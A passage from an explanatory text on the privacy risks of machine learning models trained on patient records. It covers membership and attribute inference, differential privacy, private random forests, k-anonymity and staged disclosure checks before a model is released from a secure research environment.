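Membership is most revealing when everybody in the training data shares something private, as the patients of an HIV clinic or an addiction programme do. It can also be revealing in a mixed dataset. Suppose a study recruits 500 people with a disease that affects, say, 1% of the population, and 500 people without it. An outsider who learns that somebody took part can raise their estimate of the chance that the person has the disease from 1% to 50%.

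If a model's training data cover everyone admitted to a large general hospital, membership reveals much less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that it may still show where a person receives care. The paper also argues that detecting membership is not automatically a privacy harm, especially when the training records carry no names, because the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. A model passes the paper's proposed test if the details that reveal membership do not single out one individual.

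This is a reasonable standard for records made of common values, but few detailed hospital records would meet it, because a list of exact laboratory results usually fits one patient. The more important question for a data holder is whether someone, such as an insurer, an employer's occupational health service or a relative, could plausibly have those results without knowing the diagnosis.

### How strong the attacks are on realistic models

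Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to models that people would use in practice. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as altering the photographs at random during training. In a further version, they started from a network already trained on other images.

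| Training of the photograph classifier | Accuracy on new photographs | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Carlini and colleagues | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% |

In that case, the more accurate model also revealed less about its training records. On a table of shopping records, however, measures against overfitting reduced the true positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8% but also lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

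Jebreel and Sánchez also object that in most experiments half of the candidates are members, whereas an outsider usually picks from a much larger population. The following calculation uses 100,000 candidates and an attack with a true positive rate of 2.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of candidates in the training data | Members found | Others wrongly labelled | Share of labels that are right |
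|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 27 | 99 | 21% |

A stricter threshold helps, but a real attacker has to choose it using the comparison models, and it may not suit the target. When Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on the second classifier in the earlier table, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. About 91% of the "member" labels were correct when 10% of candidates were members, and 67% when 1% were. When they repeated the training, the attack flagged different records as vulnerable, although a ranking of records by risk was more stable. A data holder therefore cannot make a model safe by finding the vulnerable people in one run and deleting their records.

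Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require an attack to work on a model that is not badly overfitted and has competitive accuracy, to be right at least 95% of the time when 10% of candidates are members, and to be practical to run. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all of these conditions on any dataset.

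Many of the failures come from the models under attack. Of the 37 combinations of attack and dataset with enough information to judge, 27 used overfitted models. Researchers have therefore often tested attacks on poor models, which does not show that the attacks fail on good ones. The computation condition is also too strict for the models in most research environments. It counts any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but Carlini and colleagues trained each photograph classifier in six minutes, so 256 of them take about 26 hours. A model trained on a few thousand patients' records often takes only seconds to train.

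Jebreel and colleagues also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover only part of a population, somebody outside the data might match the details the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being included. If the data cover the whole population, everyone already knows that the target is included. The first argument is weak when the attacker knows enough details that only the target would match them. The second holds for a census but not for a register of every HIV patient in a city, because outsiders do not know who belongs to that population.

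*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on language models. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model trained on about 7 million texts, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713, and they estimated that recovering even the most exposed one with 90% confidence would take more than 230,000 attempts.

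These models were trained on each text once, as is common for very large models. A hospital that adapts a language model to its own letters may well train it on them several times. In another experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten, so the weak results at large scale do not show that a small clinical model is safe.

Evidence from patient records is more mixed. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of a patient group. For each patient, they compared the predictions of about 100 models trained on the patient's earlier records with those of about 100 that were not. The table shows how often the predictions differed significantly for emergency-department records.

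| Model | Earlier records, used in training | Later records of the same patients, never used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% |

The 93.53% figure is not the share of patients an attacker could identify, because comparing 100 models with 100 others can detect a shift far too small to notice in the single model an attacker has. The ranking is still informative, since Knolle and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on new patients and the forest's predictions still depended on individuals far more than the regression's did. Good training practice may protect an image classifier, but a forest tuned for accuracy can still have small leaves that return a patient's own outcome.

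The results in the last column weaken the assumption that an attacker needs the exact training record. For a few patients, a record from a later visit was enough to show a trace of the earlier record.

An attack's accuracy on the most vulnerable records can also be higher than its average. Alrawajfeh and colleagues scored a likelihood-ratio attack on TabPFN and TabICL separately for each record, and it was almost always right about the most vulnerable maternity patient. The sceptics' results show that a single positive label is weak evidence in most settings, but not that every patient in a small clinical dataset is safe.

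### Guessing a missing value

In attribute inference, an outsider who knows part of a record uses the model to guess the rest. Suppose the outsider knows that Ben was readmitted and knows everything else in his record except whether he smokes. The outsider enters Ben's details into the model twice, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker. If the model gives a readmission probability of 0.62 for the smoker and 0.35 for the non-smoker, the outsider guesses that Ben smokes, because he was in fact readmitted.

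The main objection to calling this a leak is that the guess might be just as accurate without the person's own record, which was also an objection to the census attack. If smokers return to hospital more often, any good readmission model will reflect that pattern, and anyone can apply it to a stranger. Such a guess is population inference rather than leakage about a person.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks that query a model with imputation, which fills in a missing value from other people's records without using the model. On a large set of Texas hospital records, imputation and always guessing the most common ethnicity were each right 72% of the time, and the best attack was right 74% of the time. Several earlier attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

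The model was more useful to an attacker who knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans checked the 100 patients each method ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was right for 62 of its 100 and the query attack for 60. With only 50 records, imputation was right for 24 and the query attack for 33. The query attack's advantage came from patterns in the population, so leaving a patient out of the training data would not have protected that patient.

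Whether guessing a person's ethnicity or diagnosis from general patterns counts as a privacy risk is partly a question of policy. Jayaraman and Evans think it can, because a correct guess may harm the person as much as one that depends on their training record. But disclosure control cannot forbid such guesses in general without forbidding research, since a published finding that smokers are readmitted more often supports the same kind of guess.

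Checkers can still ask for protection when a pattern is nearly certain for a whole group. Preen and Smith suggest flagging a model for class disclosure if any probability it gives for a training record is below k divided by the number of training records. With k = 10 and 10,000 records, the limit is 0.1%. They acknowledge that this rule may seem excessively strict.

### Separating the pattern from the person

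The clearest test is to train the model twice, with and without the person's records, and compare how well the inference works. If it works equally well both times, the inference comes from the population. If it works only with the person's records, the model is leaking them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* explains that the European Data Protection Board's July 2026 draft guidelines use the same comparison for anonymised data. Knolle and colleagues applied the idea to thousands of patients at once.

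Training many extra models can take a lot of computing, so a checker may instead use one model and compare people in its training data with people who are not in that data. SACRO-ML does this with a measure called the attribute risk ratio. Smith and colleagues describe a simulated attacker who knows every value in a record except one.

1. The program tries every possible value of the missing attribute, dividing continuous attributes such as weight into steps, and notes how confident the model is each time.
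2. If one value gives the highest confidence, and that confidence exceeds a set threshold, the program guesses that value. For a continuous attribute, it can guess a single unbroken range. Otherwise it answers "don't know".
3. It counts the share of records that it guessed correctly, first among the training records and then among the test records. For a continuous attribute, the guessed range must lie within 10% of the true value.
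4. It divides the training share by the test share.

The following results are invented, for a model with 1,000 training records and 500 test records.

| Missing attribute | Correct guesses, training | Correct guesses, test | Attribute risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 300 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 120 (12%) | 20 (4%) | 3.0 |
| Rare blood group | 3 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1.5 |

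The model helps an outsider guess who smokes, but it helps equally for people inside and outside the training data, so the guesses rest on a general pattern. For diabetes, the attack succeeds three times as often on patients in the training data as on other patients, probably because of their own records. Smith and colleagues say a model leaks only when the ratio of these two success rates is above 1, and they leave staff and researchers to discuss which attributes matter.

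A ratio slightly above 1 may be due to chance. The blood-group result rests on four correct guesses, and one more among the test patients would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 0.75. The ratio is also an average over all the records, so it could be 1.0 for smoking even if the model reveals whether a few patients smoke because it was trained on their records. A checker worried about particular people needs to compare models trained with and without their records.

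### What limits on a query service achieve

A hospital that runs a query service can decide what each answer contains, how many queries it allows and who may send them. One common restriction is to return only the predicted category instead of a probability, which removes much of the information that the likelihood-ratio attack uses. In the tests on TabPFN by Wahdany and colleagues, attacks that used only categories were weaker than attacks that used probabilities, but they still revealed some information about membership.

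Returning only the predicted category protects typical patients more than unusual ones. Ana gets the answer "readmitted" whether or not the model trained on her record, so the answer reveals nothing about whether it did. About 80% of models trained on Ben's record would predict readmission for him, according to the curve in the earlier example, and almost none of the others would, so the answer "readmitted" alone would still expose his membership.

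Query limits do little against membership inference, because most of the attacker's computation goes into the comparison models and the target receives few queries. Jebreel and Sánchez sent the target a single query for each record in a table, and 18 for each photograph. At one query per person, a limit of 100 queries a day would still let an outsider test 100 people a day. Limits help more against attacks that need many answers, such as copying a model or working through a nearest-neighbour table patient by patient. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* warns that an attacker can evade them by spreading queries over many accounts, so the hospital also has to check who its users are.

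With a service, unlike a released file, the hospital can retrain the model or shut it down when attacks improve. But it cannot recall the answers it has already given, and an outsider who kept them can apply a stronger attack to them later.

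## Differential privacy and other ways to repair the count rule

A hospital that runs a query service limits what outsiders see after training, but it can also limit how much any one patient's record affects the model during training. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets such a limit, usually by adding random noise. Other remedies add conditions to the minimum-count rule, coarsen the training data, or delete counts from the finished file.

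### Noise on a single count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain condition. The true number is 12, and an outsider who knows every other patient's status wants to find out whether Ann is the twelfth. The hospital adds to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes larger values exponentially less likely. If this noise has an average absolute value of 1, the probability density of publishing a value z is ½e^(−|z − 12|) with Ann's record and ½e^(−|z − 11|) without it.

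If the hospital publishes 12.7, the densities are proportional to e^(−0.7) with Ann's record and e^(−1.7) without it, so the figure is e, or about 2.72, times as likely with her record. For any published value, this ratio is between 1/2.72 and 2.72. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that Ann had the condition can become at most 73% sure.

The general definition covers any procedure M that uses randomness to turn a dataset into a result. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

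Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. For a count, the noise needs an average size of 1/ε.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to | Average error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.1 |
| 30 | about 10 trillion | almost 100% | 0.03 |

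The mathematics does not determine which privacy budget is small enough. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) note in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that practitioners have no guidelines for setting it.

Many methods use a looser version that adds a small number δ, roughly the probability that the limit fails, to the right-hand side. Publishing the full record of one patient chosen at random from n would satisfy this version with a δ of about 1/n, so δ needs to be much smaller than that.

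### Checking a result and checking a procedure

k-anonymity is a property of a published table, so a checker can confirm it by counting identical rows. The rows do not show how the data holder produced them. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, point out that anyone can make a k-anonymous table by picking a few people's records and copying each one k times. Such a table passes even if the checker treats every column as a quasi-identifier, although it consists of real people's exact records.

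In a less artificial example, only one resident of a town is worth more than $10 million. A 20-anonymous file lists the net worth of everyone in one group as $900,000 to $35 million. Readers can conclude that the rich resident is in the file, belongs to this group and is worth $35 million. The other 19 rows do not hide him, because the top of the range comes from his record.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a figure. Nobody can tell from a published count of 13 whether the hospital added noise to it, so a checker has to examine the program.

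### Limits that add up over releases

If a hospital publishes two results, each with a budget of 0.5, together they satisfy differential privacy with a budget of 1. This property is called composition. It applies to the differencing example, in which two teams counted the same condition in slightly different age groups. If each count has a budget of 0.5, a reader who subtracts one from the other, or combines them in any other way, can learn no more than a budget of 1 allows.

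Composition also applies to publishers who never consult each other, such as the two hospitals whose anonymised files together revealed Alice's diagnosis. If each hospital had used a budget of 0.5, the combined limit on what the files revealed about her would have been 1. The minimum-count rule offers no way to add up the risk from separate tables.

When a procedure calculates several results from separate groups of people, each person affects only one result, so the overall privacy budget is the largest of the individual budgets. When the same people contribute to every result, the budgets add up. If a hospital answered the same question 100 times with a budget of 1 each time, the total budget would be 100 and almost no protection would be left, because outsiders could average away the noise. A secure research environment therefore has to keep a running total for each dataset and decide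 when to stop releasing results.

### What the definition allows

Differential privacy still lets people learn about groups. In the survey where all 200 students had tried cannabis, readers would still learn from a noisy count of 199 that nearly every participant had tried it. A differentially private model can also reveal that smokers return to hospital more often. The definition limits what readers can learn from the inclusion of any one person's record. The Census Bureau used the same standard to separate leaks from good guesses.

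The limit also weakens for people who contribute several rows. For k rows, the limit on the ratio is e^(kε), so a patient with ten visits and a budget of 1 per row has a limit of 22,026 instead of 2.7. A hospital can avoid this by defining the two datasets in the inequality as differing in all of one patient's rows.

The protection also depends on what "differ in one record" means. Some programs assume that one dataset has an extra record, while others assume that one record has different contents, which is equivalent to deleting one record and adding another. The same noise can therefore give half or twice the protection that a user expects. Lu and colleagues found such a mismatch when they tested a differentially private random forest and measured more privacy loss than its budget should have allowed.

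### Forests with random splits and noisy counts

An ordinary decision-tree program reads the data every time it chooses a split, and in a differentially private version each reading uses up some of the privacy budget. In *A Practical Differentially Private Random Decision Tree Classifier*, Jagannathan, Pillaipakkamnatt and Wright (2012) found that a private version of a standard tree program predicted poorly. Their alternative reads the data only once for each tree.

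1. The program picks attributes and split points at random, without using any records, until each tree reaches a fixed depth.
2. It passes every training record through every tree and counts the outcomes in each leaf.
3. It adds Laplace noise to each count and saves the noisy counts.

Each person is in one leaf of each tree, so all the counts in a tree can use the same budget without dividing it. But each person is in every tree, so the program has to divide the total budget by the number of trees. With a total budget of 1, the average error per count is 10 for a forest of ten trees and 100 for a forest of 100. An error of 10 changes little in a leaf of 500 people but makes the count for a leaf of ten useless. *Differentially- and non-differentially-private random decision trees* (2014) studies the trade-off between the better predictions that extra trees can give and the extra noise they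 require in each tree.

### Reconstructing records from noisy forests

Gorgé and colleagues tested whether the noise prevents the reconstruction attack on ordinary forests. Their solver considers complete sets of records and calculates how much noise the program must have added to each set's counts to produce the published ones. It looks for the set whose implied noise is most probable.

The experiments used forests trained on 100 records from each of the three datasets in the original attack. The forests had 1 to 30 trees, depths of 3, 5 or 7, and total privacy budgets from 0.1 to 30. The table shows the share of attributes that the attack got wrong on the COMPAS criminal records, for trees of depth 5. Random guessing got 21% wrong.

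| Trees | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 21% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 37% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| 30 | 32% | 27% | 25% | 7% |

At a privacy budget of 5, the attack recovered 93% of the attributes from a forest of ten trees. Adding trees improved the attack up to a point, usually five to ten trees, and then weakened it because each tree had a smaller share of the budget.

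Gorgé and colleagues' main finding is that only forests no more accurate than a constant guess fully resisted the attack. Their detailed results show a few exceptions, typically forests with one tree or with 20 to 30. However, they measured accuracy on the training records, so these forests might do worse on new people.

The reconstructions are consistent with the guarantee. A budget of 5 allows a ratio of 148, enough to move an attacker from a 50% guess about someone to near certainty. The definition does not directly restrict how much of a dataset an attacker can recover, though a small budget limits what the attacker can learn from each person's record.

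The results at a budget of 1 are harder to interpret. With five trees, the attack was wrong 15% of the time, six points better than random guessing. Gorgé and colleagues treat any such improvement as a breach, but even noisy counts show which attribute values are common, and an attacker who fills in common values will beat random guessing without learning anything from a particular person's record. To tell whether the attack did more than this, they would have had to compare forests trained with and without each person. The high recovery rates at budgets of 5 and above are much stronger evidence of a leak.

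The small sample probably makes the trade-off between privacy and accuracy look worse than it would be for a large hospital. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves and, with two outcomes, 64 counts. With 100 records, these counts average 1.6 people each, while ten trees with a privacy budget of 1 need noise averaging 10 in size. With 10,000 records, the average count would be 156, and the same noise would affect predictions far less. The attacker would also have to work out 100 times as many values from the same number of counts. The experiments are therefore a serious warning for studies of about 100 patients, but they do not show that a large dataset forces the same trade-off.

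### A noisy minimum count

Choosing a decision tree's splits at random wastes many of them. If a variable can range from 0 to 5,000 but nearly everyone is below 5, most random splits leave nearly everyone on one side. A shallow tree then has leaves that hold very many people, while a deep one has leaves with too few people for their counts to be reliable once noise is added.

In *Lumberjack*, Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) address this by growing random trees up to 100 levels deep and then cutting them back. The program keeps a split only if the noisy count of people at that node exceeds a threshold. This is a minimum-count rule, but the random error in each count obscures the effect of one person. For a single tree with a budget of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the smallest threshold that lets the program ignore empty nodes is 58 people. It falls to 17 with a budget of 4 and rises to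 494 with a budget of 0.1.

Testing every node separately would require a lot of noise, because each person belongs to up to 100 nodes on the path from the top of a tree to the bottom. Lumberjack tests the middle node of each path first. If that node is large enough, all the nodes above it must be too, and if it is too small, so are all the nodes below it. The program repeats this on the half of the path that is still uncertain, so each person affects at most seven tests per tree.

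Lebeda and colleagues tested Lumberjack on one census dataset of 48,842 people and four larger census-based datasets of 138,554 to 378,817 people, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 8. It was more accurate than earlier private forests at every budget, often by a wide margin. On the smallest dataset, where always guessing the most common answer is right 76.1% of the time, Lumberjack matched or exceeded the 79–82% accuracy that earlier papers typically reported. It was often more accurate than a single decision tree trained without privacy protection, but less accurate than an ordinary forest. Predicting quantities such as house prices needed larger budgets.

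Lumberjack's results suggest that a private forest can be useful when the data covers tens of thousands of people. Lebeda and colleagues measured accuracy but not resistance to reconstruction, so it is unknown how well Gorgé and colleagues' attack would work on these forests.

Lebeda and colleagues also found privacy errors in more than ten earlier papers on private trees. One common error was to stop splitting a node when everyone in it had the same outcome, without adding noise to that decision. Another method used an exact count to avoid splitting any node with ten or fewer people, which breaks the differential privacy guarantee at that threshold. Suppose an outsider knows ten of the people who would be in a node and wonders whether Ann is the eleventh. If the tree splits that node, the outsider learns that she is.

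### When removing small groups is enough

Li and colleagues proved that a minimum count can provide a form of differential privacy without adding noise to the counts, under two conditions. The data holder must define the groups without looking at the data, and the records must be a random sample that includes each person with some probability β. The data holder then deletes every group with fewer than k sampled people and publishes the rest exactly.

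Without sampling, the method never satisfies differential privacy, because adding Ann to a group of 12 always changes the published count from 12 to 13. With a 20% sample, Ann is probably left out, and a count of 13 could come from groups of many different sizes around 65. The minimum count is still needed for very small groups, because if Ann were the only person in her group, a published count of 1 would reveal her.

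With a 20% sample and a budget of 1, Li and colleagues' formula gives these values of δ:

| Minimum count, k | δ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.000000006 |

For 10,000 patients, δ should be much smaller than 1/10,000, or 0.0001. With a minimum count of 5, δ is too large. With a minimum of 10 it is only slightly below 0.0001, and with a minimum of 20 it is well below. Larger samples need higher minimums. Li and colleagues found that a minimum of 15 with a 5% sample gives about the same protection as 35 with a 20% sample or 60 with a 40% sample.

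The theorem applies to a decision tree if the program chooses its splits at random before seeing the data, draws a random sample of the records, and deletes the count for any outcome with fewer than k people in a leaf. Ordinary trees break the first condition, because the program chooses the splits that best fit the training records. Many also break the second by using every record. Bagging does not fix this, because its samples are large and can include the same patient several times. The sample must also stay secret, so a file that stores the random seed could undo the protection.

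A forest needs a fresh sample for each tree, and the trees' privacy budgets add up. Ten trees with a total budget of 1 get 0.1 each, and the theorem then allows samples of at most 9.5%. With 5% samples and a minimum of 10, δ is about 0.003 for each tree, so the minimum has to be higher. Sampling also makes the minimum more likely to delete rare outcomes. A 20% sample of 40 complications contains about eight, so a minimum of 10 would normally delete them all.

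The guarantee can also fail if the data holder publishes anything else from the same sample, even a differentially private statistic. Li and colleagues give an example in which the first result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the sample contains more men than women. A noisy percentage of men supplies that information, and the two results together reveal whether a particular person is in the sample. Drawing a fresh sample for each release avoids the problem.

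Software for this approach exists, but its settings are not simple to choose. *Utility Analysis of Differentially Private Anonymized Data Based on Random Sampling* (2024) reports that the ARX anonymisation tool produced less useful data when users allowed a larger privacy budget. The tool always took the largest sample that the budget permitted, and the data probably became less useful because larger samples require a higher minimum count.

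### Training on k-anonymous records

A researcher can also make the training records k-anonymous and leave the training program unchanged. *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this method meant to preserve accuracy.

1. They train an ordinary model and record its predictions.
2. They train a decision tree to imitate those predictions, with at least k people in each leaf.
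3. In each leaf, they choose one real record near the middle of the group and give its quasi-identifier values to everyone else in the leaf.
4. They train the model again on the altered records.

They then ran a membership attack on models trained with this method and on models trained with differential privacy. An attack score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Data and model | Protection | Accuracy on new people | Accuracy of the attack |
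|---|---|---|---|
| Census, random forest | none | 83% | 58% |
| Census, random forest | k = 50 | 83% | 51% |
| Census, random forest | ε = 10 | 81% | 53% |
| Loans, random forest | none | 92% | 67% |
| Loans, random forest | k = 100 | 92% | 51% |
| Loans, random forest | ε = 10 | 81% | 50% |
| Loans, neural network | none | 95% | 54% |
| Loans, neural network | k = 200 | 92% | 50% |
| Loans, neural network | ε = 3.1 | 87% | 50% |

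The method kept more accuracy than differential privacy in most of these tests. However, the comparison with private forests probably overstates its advantage, because Goldsteen and colleagues used an early private forest and newer methods are more accurate. According to Lebeda and colleagues, the original code for that early forest also contains a known privacy error.

The attack results are averages, which can hide a few people whom an attacker could identify with near certainty. For the loan data, Goldsteen and colleagues treated 18 attributes as quasi-identifiers and left more than 20 others unchanged, so someone who knew those could still single people out. The method also did badly on shopping records with many attributes, where accuracy fell from 66% to at most 24% even with k = 2. Differential privacy reached 42%.

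Using a real person's values for the whole group can also leave the altered data with k copies of one patient's exact quasi-identifiers, much like the trivial k-anonymous table that Li and colleagues describe. A nearest-neighbour model would store those values in its file. Goldsteen and colleagues' conclusion that the finished model contains no personal data and that its owner can share it freely is therefore too strong. Averages or ranges chosen in advance would be safer, though in their tests real values gave better accuracy.

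### Removing counts from the model file

A researcher can delete the leaf sizes from a forest's file and keep only the outcome shares, the only part used for predictions. The shares may still reveal the sizes, because a share of 0.272727 is 3/11, so the leaf probably holds 11 people or a multiple of 11. Rounding the share to 0.27 or 0.3 hides the leaf size much better.

Boosted trees have the same problem. In the earlier stroke example, the stored total H showed that a leaf held 12 people, one of whom had had a stroke. If the researcher deletes H, the leaf's correction could also come from 28 people with four strokes, or 44 people with seven. The outsider can no longer be sure which group produced it, but has only a few small groups to consider.

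Keeping only each leaf's most common outcome removes more information. IBM's differential privacy library does this in its forests and adds randomness to the choice of outcome. The trees then vote, which can make predictions less accurate, and auditors lose information they may need. Gorgé and colleagues say an attacker could adapt their method to such forests by calculating how likely different counts are to produce each published outcome, but they did not test this.

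Leaving exact counts in a file can also undo the protection from noise added elsewhere. Lu and colleagues examined a differentially private naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that stores the frequency of each outcome and summaries of the inputs. The software added noise to the number of people with each outcome, but then adjusted the noisy numbers to add up to the exact size of the dataset. If the published numbers are 61 and 39, the data contain exactly 100 people. An outsider who already knows 99 of them and wonders whether Ann is the hundredth can tell that she is, however small the privacy budget. Lu and colleagues recommend publishing only the shares, 0.61 and 0.39, but a researcher who also reports the number of patients in a paper still reveals the total.

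## Checking a complex model before release

Noise, coarser data and deleted counts can all make a model safer, but a checker at the secure research environment still has to decide whether each file may leave. The checker can read the cells of a table, but a trained model usually arrives as a binary file with up to millions of parameters, none of which describes a group of people. There is also no agreed threshold for how close a recovered record may come to the original before it counts as a disclosure. If the file stores training records, as nearest-neighbour and support-vector models do, the checker can see them by opening it with the right software, and that is enough to decide. For other models, the checker needs evidence about how much the model depends on particular people.

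### Three table rules turned into measures for models

Preen and Smith turned each of three rules that checkers already apply to tables and regressions into a measure that a program can calculate from a trained model and its training data. The table shows these measures for an invented forest of 100 trees with 20 leaves each, trained on 1,000 patients to predict readmission, with a minimum count of 10.

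| Rule for tables and regressions | Measure for a model | Result that raises a warning |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten more records than coefficients | Training records minus the values that define the branches | 1,000 records − 1,900 thresholds = −900 |
| At least k people in every cell | Number of training records that the model treats alike | One patient shares all 100 leaves with only four others |
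| No group in which everyone or no one has a property | Lowest probability that the model gives any outcome for a training record, which must be at least k divided by the number of records | The model gives one patient a 0% chance of readmission, and the limit is 1% |

These calculations take little computing. For a model without leaves, such as a neural network, the second measure depends heavily on how precisely the program compares the outputs. Rounded to two decimal places, a probability can take only 101 values, so 1,000 patients would average about ten per value. With four decimal places there are 10,001 possible values, and most patients would have a value that no other patient shares. Two environments that chose different precisions could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same network.

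### How well the measures predicted attacks

Preen and Smith tested whether models that break these rules are also the ones that attackers can exploit. They used six datasets, mostly medical, including records of 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 patients with heart failure and 583 people in a study of liver disease. On each dataset they trained single decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models with many settings, about 73,600 combinations in all. For each combination they split the data at random ten times and ran the likelihood-ratio attack on each split with 100 comparison models. If each attack trained its own comparison models, the experiment needed about 74 million of them, so a quick check that avoided even some attacks would save a lot of computing.

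Nearly all the models with the combined warning from the three measures showed some vulnerability, but so did many models without it. Preen and Smith had required complete agreement before they would treat a missing warning as a sign of safety, and the results fell far short of that. A checker can therefore refuse a model or send it back for retraining because of the warning, but the absence of a warning is not a reason to approve one.

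The test for vulnerability was lenient, however, because it counted any attack score above zero, which random guessing can produce. Under the stricter test, which required an attack to beat guessing with 95% confidence, only 451 combinations counted as vulnerable at a false positive rate of 1%, and 97 at 0.1%. The warning no longer distinguished these vulnerable combinations from the others.

Some of the 451 flagged models may be harmless, and some of the others may still leak. A test at this confidence level can wrongly flag up to 5% of harmless models, or 3,680 here. Small datasets also make real leaks hard to confirm. If Preen and Smith split the 583 people in the liver data into three equal parts, the attack had about 194 members and 194 non-members to tell apart. An attacker guessing at random would name four members without a mistake about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5%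 limit, so a model could expose four patients and still look no worse than chance.

Preen and Smith got clearer results with a different measure. They ranked all the records by the attack's confidence that they were members, then compared the share of real members at the top of the list with the share at the bottom. The difference was almost always significant, even for models without the warning. When they compared only the top and bottom 0.1% of records, it was significant for 90% of the models with the warning and more than 55% of those without. These percentages are hard to interpret for the smaller datasets, where 0.1% is one or two people, but they are consistent with the other results: models with the warning are at higher risk, but many without it are also vulnerable.

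### Rules that flag risky settings before training

A researcher can avoid some of this risk before training by ruling out settings that produced vulnerable models on other datasets. Preen and Smith ranked combinations of settings by how well the attack worked on the resulting models, then compared the rankings between datasets. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.64 for single trees, 0.67 for XGBoost and 0.72 for forests. At 0.64, the riskier of two combinations on one dataset is also the riskier on another about 82% of the time.

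Settings that are risky for one hospital's data are therefore likely to be risky for another's. Preen and Smith labelled the riskiest fifth of the settings on the intensive-care data and trained a small decision tree to recognise them, which gave them a short list of rules. Each of these three rules from the list marks a setting as high risk.

- A single tree may grow more than seven levels deep, may have leaves of seven people or fewer, and may split groups of 15 or fewer.
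- A forest has more than 35 trees, may grow more than three levels deep, and considers a random selection of attributes at each split.
- An XGBoost model has more than 12 trees, may grow more than three levels deep, and has a min_child_weight of 3 or less.

The default settings for scikit-learn forests and for XGBoost both meet these conditions. The forest rule has no condition on leaf size, although the experiment included minimum leaf sizes of up to 20 people. It would flag a forest that easily passes a minimum count of ten in every leaf.

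Preen and Smith then applied the rules to the other five datasets.

| Type of model | Settings classified correctly, on average | Share of flagged settings that were in the riskiest fifth | Share of the riskiest fifth that the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 91.4% | 68–77% | 86–98% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 80–87% | 87–95% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 76–92% | 78–94% |

The scores in the first column look better than they are, because calling every setting low risk would be right 80% of the time. The other columns are more informative, and their scores are still good for such simple rules. But the rules only rank settings against one another, so one fifth of the settings counts as high risk on every dataset, even if no model leaks, and on a study of 100 patients the other four fifths could all be dangerous. Preen and Smith suggest that researchers who want to release a model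 with high-risk settings should first show that they need them.

A model's accuracy on new people did not predict its risk well. For XGBoost models, the attack's success correlated weakly with test accuracy (τ = 0.27) but strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy (τ = 0.80). A researcher can calculate that gap in seconds, but a model with a small gap may still have memorised a few people.

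### Reviewing a model in stages

Each kind of check takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to run the easier ones early and attack only the models that pass them. The SACRO-ML toolkit covers much of this process, and Preen and Smith were adding their rules and structural measures to it when they published.

1. Before training, the toolkit compares the researcher's settings with the environment's limits and warns about risky ones. Smith and colleagues expect researchers to know that some settings are dangerous, but not to remember which.
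2. After training, the program calculates the structural measures, which takes little computing.
3. If the model still looks acceptable, the toolkit runs simulated attacks on it and writes a report for the checker.

The SACRO-ML toolkit also runs attacks on the model and detects settings that were changed after training. For example, a researcher could train a tree with a minimum leaf size of 1 and then change the recorded setting to 10. The saved model would appear to meet the limit, but its leaves would be as small as before.

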